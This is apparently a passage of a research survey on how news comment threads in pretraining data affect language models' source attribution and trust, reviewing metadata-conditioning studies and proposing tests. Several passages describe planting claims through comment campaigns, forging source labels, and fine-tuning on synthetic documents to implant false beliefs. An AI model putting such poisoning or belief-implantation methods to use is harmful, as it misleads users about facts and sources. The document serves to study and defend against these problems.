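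The paper suggests filtering comments separately from the main text and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. It also proposes comparing successive crawls and flagging pages with new comments. On a news site this would flag many ordinary threads, so searching for similar messages across unrelated sites may be more useful. A comment campaign poses the greatest risk in languages with little text online, because it needs fewer comments to make up a large share of the data. Those languages may also lose the most if comments are deleted.

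### Matching the choice to the model's use

The recommendations below are inferences from these related experiments. All the options that keep comments require the developer to find the boundary between article and thread. If the software that splits the two often fails on a particular newspaper, the developer should fix the software or leave out that newspaper's mixed pages.

| Intended use | Treatment of news threads | Main reason |
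|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about the news | Delete | Misattribution is especially harmful, and other sources supply informal language |
| General assistant with later safety training | Keep as separate documents, sample less often and mask abuse | Preserves some disagreement and informal language while limiting toxic output |
| Model released straight after pretraining | Delete, or mask abuse and train on the replies | No later training will correct toxic output or planted preferences |
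| Detecting abusive comments | Keep whole threads and mask the abuse | The model needs to recognise abuse but not write it |
| Studying or simulating public debate | Keep as separate documents at full weight, with numbered speakers | The exchange between readers is the subject |
| Language with little informal text online | Keep as separate documents after removing personal details and repeated messages | Deletion may lose scarce language, but planted comments are a greater risk |

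## Labelling passages by source and testing whether the label is learned

A developer who keeps the comments can also label them by author. The established method is metadata conditioning, which attaches information such as the web address to each training document. Researchers have mostly used it to make training more efficient, and their labels usually describe whole pages, but a page that combines an article with comments needs a label for each author. The evidence on whether a model would learn from such labels is indirect and partly contradictory.

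### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, a line with the site's domain, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", precedes each document. The model reads this line but doesn't train on predicting it. If c is the address, training lowers

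−Σ log p(x_t | c, x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is the ordinary training formula with c added to the context.

The last 10% of training, called the cooldown, uses documents without addresses so that the finished model also works without them. A model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for a normally trained model. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7%. MeCo reached that score with 160 billion tokens, 33% fewer than the 240 billion that normal training needed. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once.

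The addresses worked just as well when the researchers replaced each one with a random string, so a label doesn't need to contain a famous name. It only needs to be the same for all documents from one source. The model therefore learns what a newspaper's label means from everything that appears under it, including the comments.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu, with labels on 90% of the documents throughout training. With full web addresses as labels, training on 60 billion tokens matched normal training on 100 billion. The benefit appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models averaged 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule and found no gain, possibly because their data, models and testing software differed from MeCo's.

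In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that some labels sped up training, but the others, including WebOrganizer's topics and formats, did not. They traced the difference to the amount of detail in the label. Adding "Comment Section" to a page's label would therefore probably do little for benchmark scores.

| Label before the document | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
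| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, about 10 times finer | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

The differences are at most about one percentage point. Part of the full address's advantage may also be unrelated to the publisher. An address that ends in "council-raises-property-tax" contains words that the article will use, and *Beyond URLs* attributes the faster fall in training loss to this kind of copying. The domain alone, which can't summarise an article, helped about half as much.

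Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Five labels together identified each string's grammar. In the labelled training sets, half of the strings came with some or all of these labels. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

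| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

When the prompt had only five symbols, the models trained with three or more labels almost always failed. They had become worse at working out the grammar from the text itself and needed a longer prompt to catch up. This may be why Fan and colleagues saw a benefit only with worked examples. A model trained with source labels could have a similar weakness with comments. It might recognise a reader's style in a whole paragraph but miss it in a single unlabelled sentence.

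The closest evidence from news is *MAPLE* (2026), which reports pretraining on news text labelled with web address, country and continent. Models trained with these labels did modestly but consistently better than models given them only at test time. The tests used questions whose answers depend on location, and the web address probably provided most of the useful information.

### One address for two kinds of author

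MeCo would give the city-budget page a single label, the newspaper's address. That address would be part of the context for all 2,600 words, although readers wrote 77% of them. The model could learn that pages from this newspaper start with careful reporting and end with rumours and insults, but the label would not mark where the article ends and the comments begin.

Longer threads make the problem worse. Fan and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and when a document was too long for one sequence, they repeated its label at the start of each piece. A typical Guardian article with all 270 of its comments has about 20,000 tokens, so it would fill five sequences. Only the first would contain the article, and in the other four, readers' comments would directly follow the newspaper's address.

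More elaborate page labels have the same limitation. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a label that gives the content type, language, domain and source of each training example. Each example still has only one label, so everything on a mixed page would share it.

A page label could make source attribution worse than having no label. An unlabelled page may mention the newspaper once, near the top, whereas a page label ties the newspaper's name to every claim in the comments. Nobody appears to have tested whether this increases misattribution.

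### A label for each segment

The alternative is to put a new label wherever the author changes. On the city-budget page it could look like this:

| Label, read but not predicted | Text, read and predicted |
|---|---|
| City newspaper, staff report, edited | The council will vote on library opening hours in March. |
| Reader 1, comment on the report, unchecked | The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract. |
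| Reader 2, comment on the report, unchecked | Councillor Hale wants to close two libraries. |
| Reader 3, reply to Reader 2, unchecked | He voted against it last time. |

If s_j is the label of segment j, each token in that segment adds

−log p(x_{j,t} | s₁, …, s_j, all earlier text)

to the training loss. The newspaper's label still precedes the comments, but a more specific label now stands between them.

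A formula in Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, shows what the label contributes. Without one, the model has to infer the source f from the text:

p(x_t | earlier text) = Σ_f p(x_t | earlier text, f) · p(f | earlier text).

Suppose f is either "reporter" or "reader". A good model would put most of the probability on "reader" after "mayors brother got the roads contract, everyone knows it", but it might put most of it on "reporter" after a fluent 50-word comment about car parks. A label removes the need to guess the source, so it should help most with the comments that are easiest to mistake for reporting.

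No known experiment has trained a model with labels that separate reporters from readers within a page. Castillo and colleagues came closest, pretraining models of 400 million and 3 billion parameters with labels that changed about every 256 tokens. Those labels described the meaning of the upcoming text, not its author, and the models followed them even when prompts were written to override them. Castillo and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Korbak and colleagues reduced undesirable output by labelling segments as good or bad. Models can therefore learn from labels that change in the middle of a document, but it is unknown whether they would connect a claim to its author.

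The label's exact format probably matters little. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, tested five models on text with structural markers such as headings. Deleting the markers made the text after them harder to predict, but rewriting them in a different notation had no effect. Gao and colleagues' results with random strings also suggest that format matters little. Readable labels still have an advantage for attribution, because a person may later ask the model in ordinary words who made a claim.

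Readers can also forge a readable label by typing, for example, "City newspaper, staff report, edited" into a comment box and following it with a rumour. Developers can prevent this by marking labels with reserved tokens and removing imitations from the page text. Castillo and colleagues' design goes further by feeding the labels through a separate part of the model, which the page's text can't change.

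If the cooldown, the last 10% of training, included unlabelled mixed pages, the model would finish training on the kind of text the labels were meant to address. Splitting articles and threads into separate documents for this phase would avoid that.

### Learning from a source's record

A label would be more useful if the model also learned how reliable each kind of source is. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented sources. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. One training text might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and another might contain the question of what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

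Each statement about an alias began with one of two tags, here called A and B, which were also random strings. Statements tagged A always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and statements tagged B never did. For example, if a statement tagged B equated "abc" with Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else. A model could learn which tag was reliable only by comparing separate documents.

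The researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on this mixture. They then trained it on statements about new aliases, this time without questions and answers. A third of the statements had tag A, a third had tag B, and a third had a tag the model had never seen. Nothing in the new data showed which statements were right. Even so, the model later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the statements introducing them had tag A rather than tag B. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how much the model later learned from each source.

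If this also happens in pretraining, segment labels could help with more than style. If claims labelled "staff report" usually agree with the rest of the corpus and claims labelled "reader" often don't, the model might absorb less from a new "reader" claim about the mayor's brother.

The same mechanism would make a page-level label riskier. In one variation, the researchers made the tags correct only 95% of the time. When asked directly what an alias meant, the model then relied more on the tag than on whether the statement agreed with the other data. It absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. A model might likewise absorb a rumour more readily if it carried a good newspaper's label.

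The experiment has several limits:

- The data were artificial, and the effect depended on word order. It appeared only when the person's real name came last in the statement.
- On the direct question, the new tag did better than the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.
- When they trained a much smaller model from scratch on a simpler task, the effect was weak.
- Simple classifiers couldn't tell from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias.

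The last result matters most for attribution because it suggests that a model can learn less from a poor source without keeping a usable record of where a claim came from. Such a model might correctly treat the rumour about the road contract as unreliable but still attribute it to the newspaper.

### Style and agreement with other texts

Real comments contain cues about their source even without tags. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) created conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. A text in newspaper style might give one birthplace and a text in social media style another. They fine-tuned a model on both versions, then checked to which one the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

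Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) favoured the newspaper version 60.7% of the time, and Pythia (6.9 billion) 77.3%. Llama 2's preference was strong for birth dates (77.6%) but almost absent for employers (52.5%). It also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text 59.5% of the time. The careless style of comments therefore offers some protection against the rumours in them, but not much.

Li and colleagues then put "According to" and an invented newspaper's name before each biography. They divided the newspapers into two groups and varied how many other texts agreed with each. The model favoured one group's version in new conflicts when that group had nine times as much support as the other, but had almost no preference when support was equal. Similar training could reverse the model's original preference for newspaper style over the style of a novel. The researchers conclude that models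 favour sources whose claims agree with most of the other data.

If hundreds of readers repeat the same rumour on different pages, a model might come to treat it as reliable because the comments agree, even if it is false. Labels would also help only if they come before the text they describe. When the researchers moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. A label should therefore come before each comment, even on a site that displays usernames underneath.

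A model that prefers one version of a fact can still store the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued the pretraining of four models on contradictory biographies without source labels. GPT-2 XL seemed to settle on an answer through most of its 48 layers and became uncertain only in the last eight or so. The other models showed a similar pattern. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts. A model could therefore contain both the newspaper's account of the road contract and the reader's, and the wording of a question could determine which one it gives.

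### Training on claims marked as false

The word "unchecked" in a label is a mild warning. Two studies used much stronger warnings, and their results give reason to doubt that a warning beside a claim stops a model from learning the claim. Both measured belief by whether the model's answers agreed with the claim.

*Negation Neglect* (2026) trained models on documents that contained invented claims and warnings that the claims were false. The rate at which the models believed the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no warnings. The warnings thus prevented only about 4% of the increase. Denials in the same sentence as the claim largely kept the models from believing it.

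The finding suggests that the wording of a correction on the city-budget page could make a large difference. A model trained on "The mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract. The previous statement is false" might learn the rumour, while one trained on "The mayor's brother does not hold the road-repair contract" should mostly learn the correction.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found similar results a year earlier in *Believe It or Not*. They generated 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and ordinary web text. Some claims were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and others were plausible to a non-expert, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.

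In one experiment, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The model easily identified the notice when the researchers showed it these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, so it could understand a warning and still learn the claim from the text that followed.

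Slocum and colleagues did find one approach that worked, which was to replace the documents with conversations and instruct the model to pretend that the claim was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model didn't treat the claim as true. The same instruction was less effective in front of ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that pretending confines the learning to a kind of role-play, separate from the model's usual answers.

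They also varied how credible the documents looked. It made no difference whether a document cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear.

The two studies in which models did respond to sources may have had a different result because their source cues were more useful for prediction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags and Li and colleagues' newspaper names indicated which of several claims would agree with other documents. In *Believe It or Not*, all the documents about a claim supported it, whatever institutions they cited. The model could therefore predict them well by learning the claim, and using the source would have improved its predictions little.

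This explanation suggests that the label "reader, unchecked" would be informative about truth only if the corpus also contained documents that confirm or contradict readers' claims. Much of what people write under local news, such as a rumour about a road contract, may never appear anywhere else.

Denials have worked when placed within a sentence, so another option is to put the attribution there too. The comment could become "One reader claimed, without giving evidence, that the mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract." This hasn't been tested on comments, and an attribution is weaker than a denial because it leaves open whether the claim is true. Software would also have to rewrite the comment, which can introduce errors. It would be simpler and safer to add a fixed phrase such as "One reader wrote:" and leave the comment in quotation marks, but the phrase would be outside the reader's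 sentence, so it might work no better than a label.

### Why pretraining may differ from fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on source cues and warnings comes from fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of claims. Pretraining differs in ways that could make labels work better or worse.

The most obvious difference is repetition. In *Believe It or Not*, models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a claim before they started to believe it. A rumour about one city's road contract might appear in only a handful of comments among billions of pages, so the model may never learn it, with or without a label. The greater risk comes from claims that readers repeat under thousands of articles, such as a popular conspiracy theory or a false statistic about immigrants.

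Labels would also be much more common than Slocum and colleagues' notices, which appeared only in a short final stage, on documents about a single claim. Segment labels in pretraining could appear on millions of pages about every subject, giving the model far more opportunity to learn what they mean. The labels would help it predict text from the first word of a segment, because "reader" signals shorter sentences and more spelling mistakes. But a model can learn this difference in style without learning anything about reliability.

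Fine-tuning also starts from a model with habits that a new model lacks. Llama 2 and Pythia had been trained on huge amounts of text when Li and colleagues measured their preference for newspaper style, and they ran no controlled test in pretraining. The instruction to pretend may have worked only because Llama 3.3 had already learned to play a role. Early in pretraining, a model has not yet formed a usual way of answering questions, so role-play has nothing to protect.

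Batch size, the number of examples processed before each adjustment to the model, may also matter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect of their tags shrank as batches grew and practically disappeared when one batch contained almost all the data. Pretraining batches are large, but each is a tiny fraction of the corpus, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would weaken the effect.

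Most models go through further training before the public uses them, and Gao and colleagues didn't study how metadata conditioning interacts with this later stage. A model might learn to distinguish reporters' writing from readers' comments in pretraining, then lose that distinction or the ability to express it.

### A test of truth and source

A test for segment labels has to measure separately whether the model treats a claim as true and who it attributes the claim to. The design below combines parts of the experiments above, and no one is known to have run it.

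It starts with 1,000 invented claims about fictional towns. Five groups of 200 differ in who makes the claim and whether it is true.

| Group | Who makes the claim | What other documents show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporter | It is true |
| 2 | Reporter | It is false |
| 3 | Reader | It is true |
| 4 | Reader | It is false |
| 5 | Nobody | Nothing |

The other documents could be council minutes or lists of contracts. Reporters and readers both have to be right half of the time, so that the model can't work out whether a claim is true from who made it, or who made it from whether it is true. This accuracy is unrealistic for a newspaper, but a separate version with more reliable reporters could test whether the model learns their record.

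The researchers should assign claims to the groups at random, because the subject of a claim can reveal its source. *DebugLM* (2026), for example, describes models that tag each answer with the training dataset behind it, and scores them by the share of correct tags. For comparison, it also tested external methods on answers from models trained without tags, and the best of these, based on a small Llama model, identified the right dataset 98% of the time on average. If readers in the researchers' test made all the claims about crime and reporters made all those about budgets, a model could likewise pass without having learned who made any particular claim.

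Style needs a similar control. Half of the readers' claims should be carelessly written, and the other half should be as fluent as the reporters' claims. If the model accurately attributes only the careless half, it is probably relying on style.

The researchers then train the same model on several versions of the pages: without labels, with the newspaper's address, with segment labels, and with attribution inside each sentence. Every claim has to appear on enough pages for the model to learn it, and a small trial can establish how many that is. For each claim, they ask two questions:

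1. Is it true that the mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract?
2. Who stated that the mayor's brother holds the road-repair contract: a reporter, a reader or nobody?

A model fresh from pretraining may not answer questions reliably. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to competing statements, and the same method works here. The researchers should ask each question with and without a source label in the prompt, as in *MAPLE*. They should use both short and long prompts, since Higuchi and colleagues found that labels can hurt when the prompt is short.

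The two answers have to be analysed together. Suppose two models give these answers for the 200 false claims by readers, and neither ever answers "nobody":

| Answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, stated by a reader | 110 | 70 |
| False, stated by a reporter | 30 | 70 |
| True, stated by a reader | 50 | 10 |
| True, stated by a reporter | 10 | 50 |

Both models correctly reject 140 of the 200 claims, so both would score 70% on a test of truth alone. But Model 1 identifies the right source 80% of the time, and Model 2 only 40%. Model 2 is also five times as likely to make the most harmful mistake, presenting a reader's false claim as a fact that the newspaper reported.

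Some models may simply tend to answer "reporter". Group 5 measures this tendency, because nobody made those claims. The rate of misattribution is then

M = P("reporter" | a reader made the claim) − P("reporter" | nobody made it).

Model 2 answers "reporter" for 60% of the readers' false claims. If it gives the same answer for 35% of the claims in group 5, M is 25 percentage points. With 200 claims in each group, the 95% interval around M extends at most about 10 points in each direction, so the test can detect a 25-point difference but not one of 3 or 4 points.

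A wrong answer can also mean that the model never understood the page. To check this, the researchers can put the page in the prompt and ask the same questions. Slocum and colleagues' model recognised a warning in its prompt but still learned the claim in training. If a model names the right author with the page in the prompt and the wrong one without it, the problem is what it retained from training. If it fails both times, the researchers may need clearer labels or a more capable model before the test can measure anything besides comprehension.

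## Testing how much authority models give publishers and users

Even a model that knows who made a claim can give that person too much or too little credit. Suppose someone pastes the city-budget page into a chatbot and asks who holds the road-repair contract. The only answer on the page is the reader's unsupported claim about the mayor's brother, and the model can mishandle it in three ways:

- It misjudges the source, for example by rating anonymous commenters as highly as reporters.
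- It rates the commenter as unreliable when asked, but presents the claim as fact anyway.
- It credits the newspaper with the reader's words.

These failures need different remedies. Better information about sources could correct a model's poor judgment, but it would do little for a model that judges sources well and doesn't act on its judgment.

In the published tests, researchers put one or more sources in a trained model's prompt and examine its answer. No known test uses a news article with its own comment thread, so the evidence about pages that combine the two is indirect.

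### A newspaper and a Reddit post

The closest match is Ahdritz and Kleiman's *The SMeL Test* (2025). They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of various sources, including the New York Times and Reddit. They then gave a model one reliable and one less reliable document on the same subject, along with unrelated web pages, and labelled each with a web address. They asked the model to write a factual summary, evaluating the sources and discarding the less trustworthy ones, but didn't say which those were.

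Each document contained a fact that the other lacked. A summary failed if another language model found the less reliable document's fact in it. In a separate task, the documents contradicted each other on a number, and the model had to give the reliable document's answer. The table shows failure rates when the reliable document was in the style of the New York Times.

| Model | Summary, with Reddit | Summary, with 4chan | Contradiction, with Reddit |
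|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| o4-mini | 78.8% | 29.8% | 6.3% |
| o3 | 86.7% | 54.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 | 91.3% | 66.0% | 34.0% |

When the sources disagreed, all five models usually sided with the newspaper. Most summaries included the Reddit fact when the sources didn't conflict. The claim about the mayor's brother is like the Reddit fact in the summary task, because nothing in the budget report contradicts it.

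The summary scores probably overstate the problem. Ahdritz and Kleiman classify Reddit as potentially trustworthy, unlike fan fiction or anonymous manifestos. Their scoring also counts any use of the fact, so a summary that attributed it to a Reddit user would apparently fail. GPT-4o's 79.3% is therefore not the rate at which it presented Reddit posts as established fact.

The test provides good evidence that models can fail to act on their own judgments. Every model could identify the better source when asked separately. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a grant programme that appeared only in that story.

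The researchers repeated the contradiction task with real news articles, pairing Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserting conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. They suggest that the real articles were harder to tell apart because their styles were more similar. If so, fluent comments would also be hard to tell apart from news articles.

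### Newer models and repeated claims

There seem to be no SMeL results for newer models, but *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested a related skill on models up to GPT-5.5. It gave each model five pages that stated the same invented fact and all led back to one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. A model failed if it presented the fact as established.

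Seven models failed in 29% to 96% of the 100 scenarios, with GPT-4o at 72%. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models failed in at most 5%. These five accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims backed by independent records, so they weren't rejecting everything.

The result for o3 is surprising because the model used the Reddit fact in 86.7% of its SMeL summaries. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since Jiao and colleagues allowed a model to mention a weak claim if it hedged or named the source. That standard is also more useful for reader comments.

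Some of the low failure rates depended on how a claim's original source was worded. When the researchers wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet presented most of the weakly sourced claims as established. A reader who states a rumour confidently might therefore mislead a model that would have noticed if the reader had admitted to guessing.

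A correct judgment can also get lost between two steps of a program. GPT-4o correctly assessed 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's assessment to the summary reduced this to 3. A developer of a news assistant could similarly attach "reader comment, unverified" to each claim taken from a thread.

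### Kinds of source and particular outlets

Real outlets bring reputations that complicate a test. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this by inventing both the sources and the facts. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or other entity that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with a source above each table. The score for version A's source is

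S = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named),

averaged over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders. If a model gives the newspaper's version a probability of 50% without sources and 62% with them, S is 12 percentage points.

Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. These models therefore tended somewhat to favour a newspaper over an unknown user when the two disagreed and were clearly labelled.

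Repetition reversed this ranking. All 13 models preferred a social media user's version to a government agency's when the researchers showed the user's table twice. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second user. The second copy moved the average preference by 34 points when it came from another user and by 30 points when it came from the same one. Naming both users on a single table moved the preference by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

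Quoted replies and repeated posts could have the same effect in a comment thread. The experiment didn't test repetition against newspapers, but newspapers ranked below the government agencies that lost to repetition. Instructing models to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't eliminate it. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small Gemma model.

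Real outlet names also influence models when the content stays the same. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of equivalent news stories under different outlet names and asked which had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences that were similar across models.

The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlet names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

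Models' preferences also depended on how a source's name or credentials were written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its X handle. Models responded differently when a source was described as "established in" a certain year than when its equivalent age in years was given.

These preferences would be useful if they matched the outlets' reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) with Learn2Discern, a benchmark that uses 132 real news sites with independent reliability ratings. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the sites gave a particular figure, and measured how far its answer moved. A model that uses reliability well should change its answer more when the figure comes from a more reliable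 site.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

To find out why, the researchers had the models rate each site before answering. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the independent ratings, so their judgments were only moderately accurate. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models also only partly used those judgments.

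Schuster and colleagues found a clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?* when they compared broad kinds of source, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with each other. The results seem to conflict, but a model may favour newspapers over social media users and still barely distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one.

A model's rating of a source is therefore a poor guide to how it uses the source's claims. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a similar gap when it varied the stated author of a proposed answer. Changing the author could affect a model's reliability rating without having the same effect on its willingness to correct a mistake.

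### Sources with a stated record

Telling a model how accurate a source is should help it judge the source correctly. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question, adding that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model switched to that option after first answering correctly.

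| Model | Source correct 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma largely ignored the poor source and followed the good one more often. Qwen followed all three about equally, and GPT-5.4 seldom followed any of them. Switching to the 90% source's answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because that source is good evidence unless the model is very sure of its own answer. Some switches may also be due to chance, since the researchers didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence led a model to the same wrong option.

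Models switched answers 41.1% of the time when told only that "a subject expert" had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when told that "most people" had. A commenter who begins with "I audited the council's accounts for ten years" might gain similar authority without any evidence.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, calculated how much a source's recommendation ought to matter. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes' rule, its recommendation should change the log-odds of the recommended option, log(p/(1 − p)), by

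log(3r/(1 − r)).

This is zero when r is 25%, because the source is then only guessing. Below 25% it is negative, so the model should move away from the recommendation.

The researchers tested this on Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, which are much smaller than the models in the table. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the change by 5.89, but increased it by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models moved towards the recommendation even when its source was supposedly never right. A source described as malicious and trying to mislead them still had an average effect of about 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to 34%.

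The large Gemma model distinguished good sources from bad ones much better than the small model did. Size may be part of the reason, but the small model also reasoned in writing before answering, and the two studies used different questions and measures. A developer can't assume that a result for one model applies to another in the same family.

### Opinions that lose their speaker

There is much less evidence that models credit publishers with other people's words. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about a collection of 300 news articles, court documents and academic papers on attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 responses. Some responses presented an attributed opinion, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, as fact.

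Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. Dropping a speaker's name is different from replacing it with the newspaper's, but it could cause the same misunderstanding. If a chatbot cites the city-budget page and says without qualification that the mayor's brother holds the contract, the user will reasonably assume that the newspaper reported it. The study is too small to estimate how often this happens, only one person annotated the responses, and none of the documents was a comment thread.

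### Other explanations for misplaced trust

None of these studies compared models trained with and without comment threads, so none identifies the threads as the cause of its findings. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models have trouble weighing sources because pretraining presents all kinds of documents without metadata, so models have to tell them apart mainly by style. They didn't test this explanation, and even if it is right, it applies to the whole web, including forums and news articles with no comments.

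Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora. The counts didn't explain the models' rankings, but a model could learn an outlet's reputation from many other phrases. They also found that two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different further training, so pretraining can't be the only influence.

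Misplaced trust can arise without any web text. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial sequences, then rewarded it for following hints. It learned to follow a source whose hints contained no information. The researchers don't claim that this happened to Qwen or Gemma, but it could plausibly explain their misplaced trust without comment threads, because developers commonly train chatbots with rewards after pretraining.

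### Moving one claim around a page

A test for mixed pages should change who makes a claim and keep everything else the same. The design below gives the model the page in its prompt, whereas the test of source labels measures what a model retained from training. No one is known to have run this design.

1. Write 200 one-sentence claims about fictional towns, and a short news article with a comment thread for each.
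2. Place each claim in the article, in a comment by a named reader, or in a comment by an anonymous reader. Keep its wording identical and put neutral sentences in the two unused places.
3. Make one copy of each page with an invented newspaper's name and one without it. This gives six versions of each page, or 1,200 in total.
4. State at the top that, in earlier checks, 90% of the reporters' claims and 50% of the readers' claims were true, whether or not the readers gave their names.
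5. In separate conversations, ask how likely a new claim by that kind of author is to be true, how likely this particular claim is to be true, and who made it.

With a stated record, the first two questions have a correct answer on average, which they would lack in a test with real newspapers. The record should cover the same subjects as the claims, because Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that models may not carry a good record over from one subject to another. Five of six models gave more credit to an accurate river forecaster's explanations of other events if the explanations involved natural causes, but hardly any more if they involved spirits.

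The comments need a visible heading and the words "anonymous reader" where there is no name, because otherwise even a person couldn't identify the author.

Half of the pages should show the comments above the article, because the order of sources can affect which one a model favours. When sources contradicted each other in SMeL, Llama 3.3 70B tended to favour the first source, while GPT-4o often favoured the later one.

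Three additions would make the test more realistic:

- Have the model summarise the page, and record whether it presents the claim as fact, attributes it to the right author, attributes it to the wrong one or omits it.
- Repeat the claim in five comments, by five readers on some pages and by the same reader on others.
- Run a version with real newspapers and no stated record, choosing reliable and unreliable ones of similar popularity. This would measure the reputations that the model has already learned.

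### Scoring the answers

The following table shows invented results for one model. "Rating" is the model's average estimate for each kind of author, "belief" is the average probability it gives the claims, and the last column is how often it attributes the claims to the newspaper or its reporter.

| Author of the claim | Newspaper named | Rating | Belief | Credited to newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
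| Reporter | No | 88% | 84% | 97% |
| Reporter | Yes | 89% | 88% | 98% |
| Named reader | No | 53% | 58% | 6% |
| Named reader | Yes | 54% | 66% | 15% |
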